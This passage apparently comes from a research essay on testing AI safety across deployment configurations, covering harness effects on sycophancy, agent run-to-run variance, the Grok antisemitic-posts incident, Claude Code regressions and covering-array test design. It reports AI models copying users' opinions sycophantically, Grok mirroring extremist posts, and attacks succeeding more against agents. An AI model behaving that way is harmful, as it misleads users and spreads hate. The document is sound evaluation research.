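The average change of 0.4 points would badly mislead an integrator using either Opus or Llama 4. The two models may differ because of how often they copied the user's political leaning, values or opinions into the sub-questions when splitting a question. Opus did so for about half the items and resisted sycophancy in 18.7% of those, compared with 46.0% of the rest. Llama 4 did so for only about a quarter. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and did not test whether the copying caused the sycophancy. If it did, developers could check a new model for copying to predict whether map-reduce would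 make it more or less sycophantic.

Reversals also occur within a benchmark. Some BBQ passages don't contain enough information to answer the question, and the right response is to say so. The critic raised accuracy on these passages from 96.8% to 98.6%, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that did contain the answer. The models had become more cautious even when the text justified an answer.

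Gringras tested prompt wording separately by keeping the number of calls at four and changing only the review instructions. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22.0 points (Mistral). Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. From these results, a developer could have predicted the direction of each change for a seventh model, but the size varied too much to predict.

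The choice of harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but such a small share doesn't rule out sizeable drops in pass rates. Each answer either passes or fails, and most of the variance lies between individual answers. The average pass rates under the four conditions have a variance of about 0.0009, compared with about 0.19 for the individual answers, so even a 7.3-point drop under one harness adds little to the harness's share. Opposite shifts, such as those of Opus and Llama 4, cancel out and add nothing to it. The benchmark's share is large partly because each benchmark defines a safe answer differently. When asked directly, the models passed 90.8% of the BBQ questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

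Combining the benchmarks into one safety score doesn't help much. Gringras estimated the score's reliability at 0.251, where 0 means it cannot reliably tell models apart and 1 means it does so perfectly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the score could be anywhere from useless to very good. Gringras concludes that the score cannot justify releasing a model.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, although map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points in the analysis without Opus. The harnesses were simpler than most commercial ones. ReAct had no web search or outside data, and the models called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs with detailed records. The small ReAct effect is therefore weak evidence about agents that act on real systems.

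### When more time makes an agent worse

Wiedmann and colleagues tested agents on longer work, running each of the 432 configurations in their grid five times on each of four scientific tasks: estimating galaxies' redshift (a measure related to distance) from images, answering astronomy questions, finding promoter regions in DNA and predicting how RNA folds. For each task, the agent could use a specialist model that other scientists had published. The experiment measured success rather than safety, but a developer would face the same statistical problems measuring either.

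On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model alone, about 54% of the variance among genuine attempts came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. If a developer ran each configuration once and ranked them by score, more than half of the variance in scores would be noise. Averaging five runs per configuration would reduce that share to about 19%, and averaging twenty would reduce it to about 6%.

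*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) reports similar inconsistency across four runs of GPT-5.2 on each of a set of biology tasks. For results such as lists of genes, on average only 43% of the entries found by either of two runs appeared in both.

Time and information also clearly interact in the redshift task. The score in this table is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

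| What the agent was told | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | −0.429 | −0.441 | −0.713 |
| Which specialist model to use | −0.514 | −0.519 | −0.516 |
| Also how to load and call it | −0.605 | −0.560 | −0.380 |
| Also a full recipe for the task | 0.753 | 0.753 | 0.753 |

A longer time limit hurt agents that had no extra information and helped those that knew how to run the specialist. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that an agent without enough information may spend the extra minutes pursuing a wrong approach. A developer that had tested only agents with the third level of information would have concluded that a longer time limit improves performance.

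With the full recipe, the time limit made no difference, and every completed run reproduced the specialist's score. An integrator can therefore create some of this stability. An agent that follows a fixed procedure leaves less room for interactions than one that must work out its own, but it is also less useful for work that nobody has planned.

The importance of each setting also varied between models. Information had the largest effect on the open-weight models, but the time limit mattered more for Claude Sonnet 5. An integrator that tuned its product for one model could not assume the same priorities would suit another.

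### Tools and connected services

The astronomy task tested how agents behave when an available tool is less accurate than the language model itself. The language model alone answered 96.7% of the questions correctly, and the specialist model scored 67.1%. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. They did this even when the prompt never mentioned the specialist and it was just among the files. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

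Adding a tool can also change behaviour when changing the prompt barely does. Wiedmann and colleagues asked some agents to check their answers and told others not to submit until their own checks were convincing. Agents checked an answer against reference data in 19% of runs with no request and 22% with the strongest one. Adding a tool that scored the agent's current answer roughly tripled that share, whatever the prompt asked for. The tool was unrealistically good because it had access to the correct solution, but the comparison still suggests that a safety argument should rely more on a check built into the software than on an instruction to be careful.

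Adding a harness can also weaken a model's resistance to attack. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared language models with science agents built on them. Attacks that had mostly failed against some of the bare models were much more effective against the agents when attackers adapted to the agents' responses. The paper recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, system instructions, tools or orchestration logic change. It does not establish which parts of the harness cause the weakness, so integrators cannot yet fix it by removing one component.

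The choice of harness can also have a large effect on scores in general tasks. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three harnesses and five models in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points between harnesses, and another in which the ranking of models reversed when the harness changed.

Connected services add a further difficulty because someone other than the integrator may run them. A customer service agent might depend on a courier's tracking database, for example. If the courier changes the format of its replies, the agent receives different input even though the integrator has changed nothing. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) lists unexpected or malformed tool outputs and unavailable tools among the risks for agents. It advises evaluators to reproduce the connections and outputs faithfully in a sealed test environment.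 That guidance covers the services as they are on the day of the test, so testers would also need to simulate faults to cover later changes.

Fa and colleagues ran a similar test with files. When they corrupted some of an agent's input data, the agent noticed in 7 of 10 tasks. When they added irrelevant decoy files, it wrongly used them in 2 of 10. Ten tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but an agent that analyses corrupted data without noticing would probably also have trouble with a faulty service.

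### Grok and Claude Code

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the problem to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update was active for 16 hours, and xAI described it as "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It had put an outdated instruction into Grok's system prompt. The instruction led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even when they were extremist, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

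xAI's explanation identifies what changed, but it does not rule out the model as a contributing cause. An instruction to match other people's tone produces antisemitic posts only if the model follows it even when the tone is antisemitic. Another model might have refused with the same prompt, in which case the failure came from the combination of prompt and model. xAI would have had to run the faulty prompt with other models to find out, and it mentions no such test.

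Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 was less dramatic but is better documented. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three product changes behind it. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and most kept the default, so Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. This was close to a plain main effect, which Anthropic had measured beforehand, but it misjudged how much users would mind.

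The change of 26 March was harder to foresee. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so the model can refer back to it. To save time, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd uses of tools.

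The bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code's context management, the API and extended thinking, and it affected only sessions that had been idle at some point. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic did not catch it through code reviews, automated tests or its own use of the product. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

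On 16 April Anthropic added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic then ran broader evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see each line's effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April and said it had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

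Run-to-run variance made these problems harder to notice, because the early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic controls both the models and the harness and can see complaints from a very large number of users, but a small integrator that added the same 25-word limit to its own product would probably not have noticed a 3% drop.

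### Whether safety belongs to the model or the system

Both companies said that the fault lay outside the model. Some researchers go further and argue that testing a model by itself can rarely determine whether it is safe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of a phishing email, which may be an ordinary, polite message asking someone to open a link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never sees. To prevent all such misuse, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners.

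This argument applies even if behaviour is stable. A model could write exactly the same email in every configuration, which would make premise 2 true, and still do harm in some of them. Stable behaviour supports a safety claim only if its consequences are also much the same everywhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any context, so it makes sense to train models to refuse them. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and differ mostly on how much a developer can achieve before it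 knows where the model will run.

On a stronger version of the system view, a model can't be tested alone. *AI as systems not just models* points out that a language model does nothing without a prompt and a configuration, so what developers call a model-level test is a test of one rather bare configuration. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, accordingly treats safety as a property of a model operating through a particular harness in a particular environment.

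This description is correct, but it doesn't settle how much to test. If the bare configuration predicted the others well, developers could keep testing it alone, and there is some evidence that they can. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that with one harness for software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% and the later Opus 4 scored 73.2%. Across three harnesses, scores for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The comparison is rough because the survey took these figures from different sources and mixed two versions of Opus, but it suggests that replacing the model can matter much more than replacing the harness, at least for ordinary coding work. Model-level tests are also practical, because a developer can run one once and every integrator can use the result.

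In Gringras's data, how well direct scores predicted the safety gap between two models depended on the harness. Across the four safety benchmarks, Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by 18.2 points when both answered directly. It still led by about 13 points with the critic and 14 with ReAct, so an integrator using either harness could have chosen the safer model from the direct scores alone. With map-reduce, the lead fell to 1.8 points overall, and from 38 points to 2.4 on sycophancy.

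Model-level tests are therefore useful for choosing between models and for finding behaviour that would be unacceptable anywhere. They don't reliably support claims about every configuration, because the exceptions are large and don't show in the averages. Knowing how a harness works can help developers anticipate some of these exceptions. Gringras traced much of the map-reduce loss to missing answer options, and a developer could check other harnesses for the same fault without running a benchmark. But this check would not have been enough for Llama 4, whose score did not improve when Gringras restored the options.

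## Covering combinations of settings with few tests

A developer can discover an effect like Llama 4's unusual response to map-reduce only by running the combination of settings that produces it, and the ten-factor example has more than a million combinations. If failures need only a few settings to coincide, as Premise 3 states, the testing would be manageable, because each configuration tested covers many pairs and triples of settings at once.

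### How to build a covering array

A covering array of strength t contains every combination of values of any t factors at least once. This is a complete array for t = 2, with three factors of two values each:

| Row | Precision | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit | None | None |
| 2 | 16-bit | Code execution | Shared |
| 3 | 4-bit | None | Shared |
| 4 | 4-bit | Code execution | None |

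Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of their values. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) uses the same pattern to check a program on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. The array needs four tests instead of the eight required to cover every configuration, but it omits half of the three-way combinations, including 4-bit precision with code execution and shared memory. An agent that fails only when those three settings occur together would pass all four tests.

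The savings are much larger with more factors. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 configurations, but *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes an array that covers every pair in six rows.

Many widely used generators are greedy, and one common kind builds the array row by row. It lists every pair of values that the array must contain (12 in the small example). It then picks the row that covers the most pairs still on the list, crosses those pairs off and repeats until the list is empty. After row 1, it can pick rows 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and each adds three new pairs. But a row with 4-bit precision, code execution and shared memory would also add three new pairs after row 1. If the generator picks that row, no later row can add more than two, and the array ends up with five rows instead of four.

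In larger problems, greedy choices leave scattered pairs that are hard to fit into the same row. Yang, Song and colleagues (*SeqTG*, 2026) ran two greedy generators on 100 randomly chosen problems and found that the last 10% of pairs took about 40% of the rows. Their own generator covers the easy pairs greedily, uses a slower exact solver for the rest, and then removes any row whose pairs all occur in other rows.

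The generator takes an impossible pair, such as a web browser without network access, off its list and rejects any row that contains it. Deleting the impossible rows from a finished array would not work, because they may contain valid pairs that occur in no other row. Forbidden pairs can also imply further ones. If a browser needs a network and the integrator cuts off the network for read-only agents, no agent can have both a browser and read-only permission. The generator has to derive this implied pair, or it will search for a row that doesn't exist.

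Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give a small example in which one such rule leaves 34 of 36 configurations valid, and nine rows cover every valid pair. Serra and colleagues point out that finding the smallest possible array for two-valued factors is easy when every pair is allowed but NP-hard when some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is rarely a serious obstacle, because a developer can usually accept a few extra rows.

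### Why the arrays stay short

The ten-factor example has 45 pairs of factors, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 value pairs. Each row contains only one of the 16 combinations for any given pair of factors, so a pairwise array needs at least 16 rows. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST tutorial, lists the array sizes that NIST's free generator produced for ten factors of four values. It also gives the number of randomly chosen rows needed to cover the same combinations.

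| Settings that must coincide | Combinations to cover | Fewest rows conceivable | Rows in NIST's array | Random rows needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 16 | 30 | 145 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 | 151 | 914 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 | 657 | 2,256 |

So 151 tests can include every three-way combination from a space of more than a million configurations. The size of an array grows roughly with v^t log k, where k is the number of factors and v the number of values for each. An argument about random rows explains why. A random row contains a given combination of t values with probability 1/v^t. After N random rows, the chance that the combination is still missing is

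(1 − 1/v^t)^N ≈ e^(−N/v^t)

The number of combinations to cover is C(k,t) × v^t, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from k. Multiplying this by the chance above gives the average number of missing combinations. If that average is below 1, some set of N rows must have none missing, because the number missing in any one set is a whole number. The average falls below 1 when N is about

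v^t × ln(C(k,t) × v^t)

With t and v fixed, the logarithm grows in proportion to log k. For pairs in the ten-factor example, the argument guarantees an array of about 100 rows. NIST's generator needs only 30, but the argument correctly predicts which changes add few rows. Doubling the number of factors from 10 to 20 raises the three-way array only from 151 rows to 209, while doubling the number of values from four to eight raises it from 151 to 1,214. A developer can therefore list many factors but has to limit the number of values for each. Replacing the four inference engines with the 200 that Pape and colleagues counted would require 800 rows just to pair each engine with four precisions.

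Random testing covers pairs well but larger combinations poorly. After 100 random rows, the probability that a given combination of t four-valued settings has not appeared is (1 − 4^−t)^100, or about 0.2% for two settings, 21% for three and 68% for four. On average, the 100 rows would miss about one of the 720 pairs but around 1,600 of the 7,680 three-way combinations. Coverage declines similarly in test suites that engineers design in the usual way. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* lists one for spacecraft control that covered 94% of pairs, 67% of four-way combinations and 54% of five-way ones.

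A covering array is not guaranteed to include combinations of more settings than its strength. If an array's rows otherwise resemble random ones, the 151-row array has about a 14% chance of including the five-setting combination that triggers the invented failure, and the 657-row array has about a 47% chance. Guaranteeing coverage of every five-setting combination would take at least 1,024 rows. An array is also poor evidence about average use, because it gives rare and common combinations similar weight.

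### How many settings it takes to trigger a software fault

Whether a three-way or four-way array is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a fault, and most of the evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and counted the conditions each failure required. A single condition was enough for 67% of them. Tests of every pair would have caught 93%, and tests of every three-way combination would have caught 98%.

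Earlier studies found that pairwise tests could have detected 97% of the software faults that led to medical device recalls. The most complex of these faults, in a drug pump, needed four conditions: the patient had requested a dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

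Testing only pairs of settings can find far fewer faults than these figures suggest. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008), an earlier article with the same title as the tutorial, describes tests on an aircraft collision-avoidance module in which researchers had planted realistic faults. Pairwise tests found 53% of the faults, and finding them all required five-way coverage.

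NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?* uses the term "interaction rule" for the general pattern that most failures involve one or two factors and progressively fewer involve three or more. It concludes that covering all four-way to six-way combinations gives very strong assurance, but no guarantee. For the ten-factor example, six-way coverage would take at least 4,096 rows.

These records probably understate how many conditions a fault can require. They include only faults that someone noticed and diagnosed, and a fault that requires eight conditions might occur too rarely for anyone to report it. Even among the reported faults, only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions.

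An exhaustive test avoids this problem. JHipster is an open-source program that generates web applications after a user chooses a database, a login method, a build tool and other options. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, built and tested all 26,256 variants of one version. Two people spent about four months preparing the tests, which then ran on 80 machines for four nights. They found that 35.7% of the variants failed and that six faults explained nearly all of the failures. Five of the faults appeared only when two particular settings were combined, and the sixth required a combination of four. The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers used for testing had revealed none of the six faults.

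A pairwise array of 41 rows found five of the six faults, and a three-way array of 126 rows found all six. The three-way array caught the four-setting fault partly by luck, but that fault affected one variant in 18, so it was likely to appear in 126 rows. Random samples of 41 and 126 variants found 4.5 and 5.3 faults on average, so the arrays' advantage was modest, and it mattered most for rare faults. Combining the MongoDB database with login through social networks broke only 128 variants, about 1 in 205. A random sample of 126 has roughly a 46% chance of including one of these variants, whereas a pairwise array always includes at least one.

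Similarly, across almost 300,000 test suites for eight open-source projects, Qin and colleagues found that the share of value combinations a suite covers predicts how well it detects faults.

### Whether the same pattern holds for learned models

The structure of ordinary programs helps explain these results. Programs branch on conditions, and a fault may lie in a branch that runs only when, for example, pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Programmers seldom make one piece of code depend on eight conditions at once. In a language model, the probability of each token can depend on everything in the context, rather than on hand-written branches. Eight settings might therefore each make a bad action slightly more likely and cause it only when they occur together. The results from ordinary software don't establish whether models fail this way.

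Much of an integration is ordinary software, including the chat template, the parser and the harness, and the fault data apply fairly directly to these parts. For instance, Azure's poor scores for gpt-oss-120b resulted from a combination of only two settings, an old version of vLLM and a request for high reasoning effort. Covering arrays are well suited to finding faults that depend on so few settings.

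Agents are also harder to test because they act in long sequences. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that covering combinations may be less effective for software that depends on the order of events. A test that set every option correctly but finished in ten minutes would have missed Claude Code's forgetfulness bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

How a learned model handles a combination depends partly on how often that combination appeared in its training data. Many traditional software faults, by contrast, appear as soon as the right combination occurs once in a test, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*. In their pilot study with several classical machine-learning methods, making some combinations more common than others sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not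 always remove the effect. A tester who cannot see the training data therefore has little basis for guessing which combinations a model handles badly.

### What pairwise tests missed in M3-Test

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much a short list of tests can miss on learned models. They gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures, then altered the pictures and the wording in ways that should not affect the answer. The five image changes were blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast. The five text changes were typing errors, neighbouring-key errors, scanner-style character confusions, irregular spacing or punctuation, and random capitals. They applied each change at four strengths. Two annotators checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all of them kept their meaning.

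This gave each question 20 tests with only the image changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 400 with both changed. Wan and Wang ran them all, along with the unaltered questions, and collected about 2.6 million answers. With all the results, they could simulate any shorter test plan and count what it would have missed.

The table shows results for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. For each model, it covers only the questions that the model answered correctly in their unaltered form and in all 40 single-change tests. A question counts as affected if the model answered it incorrectly in at least one joint condition.

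| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed all 40 single-change tests | 540 | 658 |
| Affected questions | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Joint answers that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
| **Affected questions found with 25 joint tests each** | | |
| Random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

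In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained character confusions. When both changes were present, it answered "Brown".

Each affected question failed in only about 7 of its 400 joint conditions on average, so the overall failure rate was just half a percent even though more than a quarter of the questions had a hidden weakness. Average performance on these data would look very good, but it would be false to claim that any affected question passes under every condition.

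Random variation and grading errors explain only a small part of this. Wan and Wang reran every failed joint test of the two Qwen models, and about 90% failed again. Fewer than 1% of matched tests that had passed failed when rerun. They also reviewed 71 failures from questions that had failed in only one joint condition, where a single grading mistake would matter most. They upheld 57 of them after resolving disputes over synonyms and answer formats.

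Wan and Wang's pairwise arrays treated the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change and its strength as four factors. Twenty-five rows cover every pair of values. Only one row combines blur with typing errors, so that pair is tested at a single combination of strengths, but many failures depended on the particular values of all four factors. The same failures would depend on only two factors if the tester defined them as "altered image" and "altered wording", with 20 values each, but a pairwise array for those two factors is the full grid of 400 combinations. So the number of settings that must coincide to cause a failure depends partly on how the tester defines the factors, and a definition that makes premise 3 true may require testing every combination.

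Tests of a learned model also need many tasks per row. In JHipster, every variant with the faulty settings failed, so one build was enough to reveal each fault. In *M3-Test*, the worst pairing for Qwen2.5-VL, blur with neighbouring-key errors, caused failures in only 4% of the cases where the model had passed with each change separately. A developer who tried this pairing on one question would probably see nothing wrong.

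Passing a pairwise array roughly halves the risk that a question will fail elsewhere in the grid. Based on Wan and Wang's counts, about 16% of the Qwen2.5-VL questions that passed all 25 rows would still fail elsewhere, compared with 29% before those tests. For Qwen3-VL, the share falls from 26% to 13%. But a safety claim about every condition needs that share to be zero, so passing tests that cover every pair is much weaker evidence here that no failures remain than the software record would suggest.

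The most successful plan ranked the 400 conditions by how often they had caused failures in the other three models, on different pictures, and tested the worst ones first, without aiming for coverage. Its success means that different models share a pattern of failures, which a statistical prediction about untested combinations would also need. But the plan requires collecting the other models' results first, which Wan and Wang put at 327,000 to 420,000 queries. Testing a new model on 300 questions then takes 10,000 to 13,000 more. About 7% of the questions that passed would still fail under other conditions in the grid.

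These percentages probably don't apply to commercial agents. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, the errors were wrong answers rather than harmful acts, and Wan and Wang varied the inputs, not tools or permissions. No comparable study has tested every agent configuration in a grid and counted the unsafe actions that a covering array would have missed. Without such a study, a developer cannot assume that its agent's failures will resemble JHipster's more than Qwen's.

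### Random outputs, free text and missing factors

Even if every failure depended on only two settings, one run per row would not be enough for a model whose outputs vary. If a configuration fails with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with 1% probability, a tester needs 299 runs. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the tester needs nearly 30,000.

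At 299 runs per row, the 30-row pairwise array takes 8,970 runs and the 151-row three-way array takes 45,149. If each task takes ten minutes, the three-way array needs about 10 months of agent time, which a developer could finish in a day by running a few hundred agents in parallel. To detect failures that occur once in 10,000 runs, the three-way array would need about 4.5 million runs, or 86 years of agent time.

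Varying the other settings uses these runs more efficiently than repeating identical rows. If a pair of settings causes the failure regardless of the rest, 299 runs that contain the pair are equally informative whether the other settings stay fixed or change. A balanced set of 4,800 runs, in which every pair appears equally often, tests each pair about 300 times. It also covers many more three-way combinations, but it makes fewer attempts at triggering a failure that needs a particular third setting.

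Someone must also decide whether each run failed, which software testers call the oracle problem. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe checking for crashes as the solution that takes the least effort, but that check would miss an agent that emails a customer's records to the wrong person. The tester will usually need another model to grade the runs, and at 45,149 runs, even a grader that wrongly flags 1 run in 1,000 would produce about 45 false alarms for people to investigate.

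Free text is harder to fit into an array because the tester has to divide it into a few values. Testers usually sort inputs into classes and assume that if one member of a class works, they all do. That assumption is doubtful for system prompts. The sentence that limited Claude Code's answers to 100 words was one instruction in a long prompt, and most testers would have put the prompts with and without it in the same class. *M3-Test* provides more direct evidence of the problem. For Qwen2.5-VL, tests that altered both image and text at maximum strength missed 63 affected questions, more than half of which failed when the text change was one step weaker. One reason is that each strength used its own random edits, so a stronger version did not contain all the errors of a weaker one.

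A partial remedy is to use a different prompt each time a value such as "long rulebook" appears in the array. The tests then sample several prompts of that kind instead of relying on one, although they still cannot cover the unlimited number of possible prompts.

A covering array also guarantees nothing about factors that nobody listed. An unlisted factor keeps whatever value it has in the test laboratory. If every test session runs without a break, idle time is the same in all 657 rows of a four-way array, and none of them will trigger a bug that appears only after an idle hour. Since extra factors add few rows, developers should include any that might matter, such as idle time, server load and the age of stored memories. Past incidents can suggest many of these factors, but not ones that have yet to cause trouble.

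### Finding combinations that the tests lacked

Records of real use can reveal some of these gaps. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a measure of how far one set of data contains combinations that another lacks. Let T be the set of t-way combinations in the tests and F the set that occurs in real use. The coverage difference is

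number of combinations in F but not in T ÷ number of combinations in F

The difference is 0 if the tests included every combination that customers use, and 1 if they included none of them. If customers use 2,000 three-way combinations of settings and the tests lacked 300 of them, the difference is 0.15. Swapping T and F usually gives a different result, because the tests may include many combinations that no customer uses.

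Kuhn illustrates this in *Assured Autonomy* with models that detect aeroplanes in satellite images of California. One dataset had 21,151 images from the south of the state and the other had 10,849 from the north. Researchers described each image by 12 features and divided each feature into three ranges. A model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a model trained on the northern images did just as well on the southern ones, despite having about half as much training data.

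The coverage differences fit this result. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs of feature values in the northern images, while the northern set lacked only 2% of the southern pairs. The model trained on more images had therefore been trained on a smaller share of the combinations it was later tested on. This is one example with two data sets, the explanation came after the result was known, and it concerns training data rather than tests. Kuhn calls the method promising and says empirical studies are still to come.

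The coverage difference counts only combinations that occur in use. For an integrator, this addresses a long-standing objection to combinatorial coverage in machine learning, that most possible combinations never occur naturally. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that such measures use simple features of inputs and outputs, so a tester can apply them without access to the model's internals.

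A low difference means only that the combinations occurred in the tests, not that the model handled them well. The measure also counts a combination that occurs in one session the same as one that occurs in a million. The list of missing combinations may be its most useful output. A developer can sort that list by how often customers use each combination, or by how much damage an agent with those permissions could do, and test the ones at the top first.

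## Estimating or bounding behaviour in settings nobody ran

Even with carefully chosen tests, most of a large configuration space stays untested. A developer can estimate an untested configuration's failure rate from the results of related ones, or test the configuration it expects to be most dangerous and treat that result as an upper bound for the others. Estimation requires behaviour to change predictably between configurations, which is the weaker form of premise 2, while a bound only requires the developer to know the direction of the change.

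### Adding up the effects of settings

A hierarchical model, in the statistical sense, divides each configuration's failure rate into parts:

log-odds of failure = overall level + factor effects + interactions + leftover

The odds of failure are the number of failures per success, and taking logarithms turns effects that multiply the odds into effects that add. A factor effect applies wherever a particular value, such as 4-bit precision, occurs. An interaction applies wherever two particular values, such as 4-bit precision and code execution, occur together. The leftover is the effect specific to the exact configuration. The method is called hierarchical because it also estimates how much each type of effect varies, and uses that estimate to set how much weight to give any single result.

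A developer that has tested each part of a configuration in some other configuration can estimate how the untested combination will perform by adding up the effects of its parts. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents, where an average run of one popular benchmark costs $350 to $500. They give each language model and each harness an ability score, then predict success on a task from the sum of the two scores minus the task's difficulty. Suppose one model solves 60% of tasks of equal difficulty with an old harness and 75% with a new one. The new harness has doubled its odds of success, from 1.5 to 3. If a second model solves 80% of the tasks with the old harness, its odds are 4, and the method predicts that the new harness will double them to 8, a success rate of 89%.

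To test this, Ge and colleagues hid the results of some agents whose model and harness each appeared in other agents. Their predictions beat a baseline that used each task's average success rate. But they scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. AUC measures only the ranking, so it can't show whether the predicted rates are accurate, which a safety claim requires. For example, halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged.

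The method also has no interaction term, so in its estimates a harness that helps one model must help them all. It could not have represented the sycophancy results in which map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse and Llama 4 better. And it has no score for a harness missing from the data, so it can't be applied to most software that integrators write themselves.

### Pulling results toward the group mean

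Statistical models of this kind also adjust the results of configurations that the developer did run. Suppose a group of similar configurations fails 4% of the time on average, and their true rates vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The estimate for each configuration is a weighted average of its own result and the group mean. The weight on its own result is

variance between configurations ÷ (variance between configurations + sampling variance)

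With 50 runs at a failure rate near 4%, the sampling variance is about 7.7 squared percentage points, so the weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 7.7), or 34%.

| Configuration | Failures | Raw rate | Weight on own result | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 50 | 0% | 34% | 2.6% |
| B | 5 of 50 | 10% | 34% | 6.1% |
| C | 50 of 500 | 10% | 84% | 9.0% |
| D | Not run | – | 0% | 4.0% |

The pull toward the mean, known as shrinkage, makes sense for A, because 50 clean runs are weak evidence of a zero failure rate. It is harder to justify for B, which may have been unlucky but may also really fail 10% of the time, in which case the calculation has hidden part of the problem. Shrinkage reduces error on average across the group, but partly by making unusual configurations look ordinary. A developer concerned about the worst configuration should follow up B's result with more runs of B.

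The estimate for D is the group mean of 4%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 8%. That range comes from the leftover term. More runs of A, B and C would make the 4% estimate more precise but would not narrow the spread around it. If the true rates follow a bell curve, about 31% of the untested configurations fail more than 5% of the time, even though the group average is below 5%.

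The bell curve is an assumption, and rare exceptions violate it. If the developer's sample in the earlier ten-factor example contained none of the 1,024 bad configurations, the estimated spread would be close to zero. The method would then assign a rate near 1 in 10,000, with little uncertainty, to every configuration, including those that fail one run in five.

### What agent data can and cannot separate

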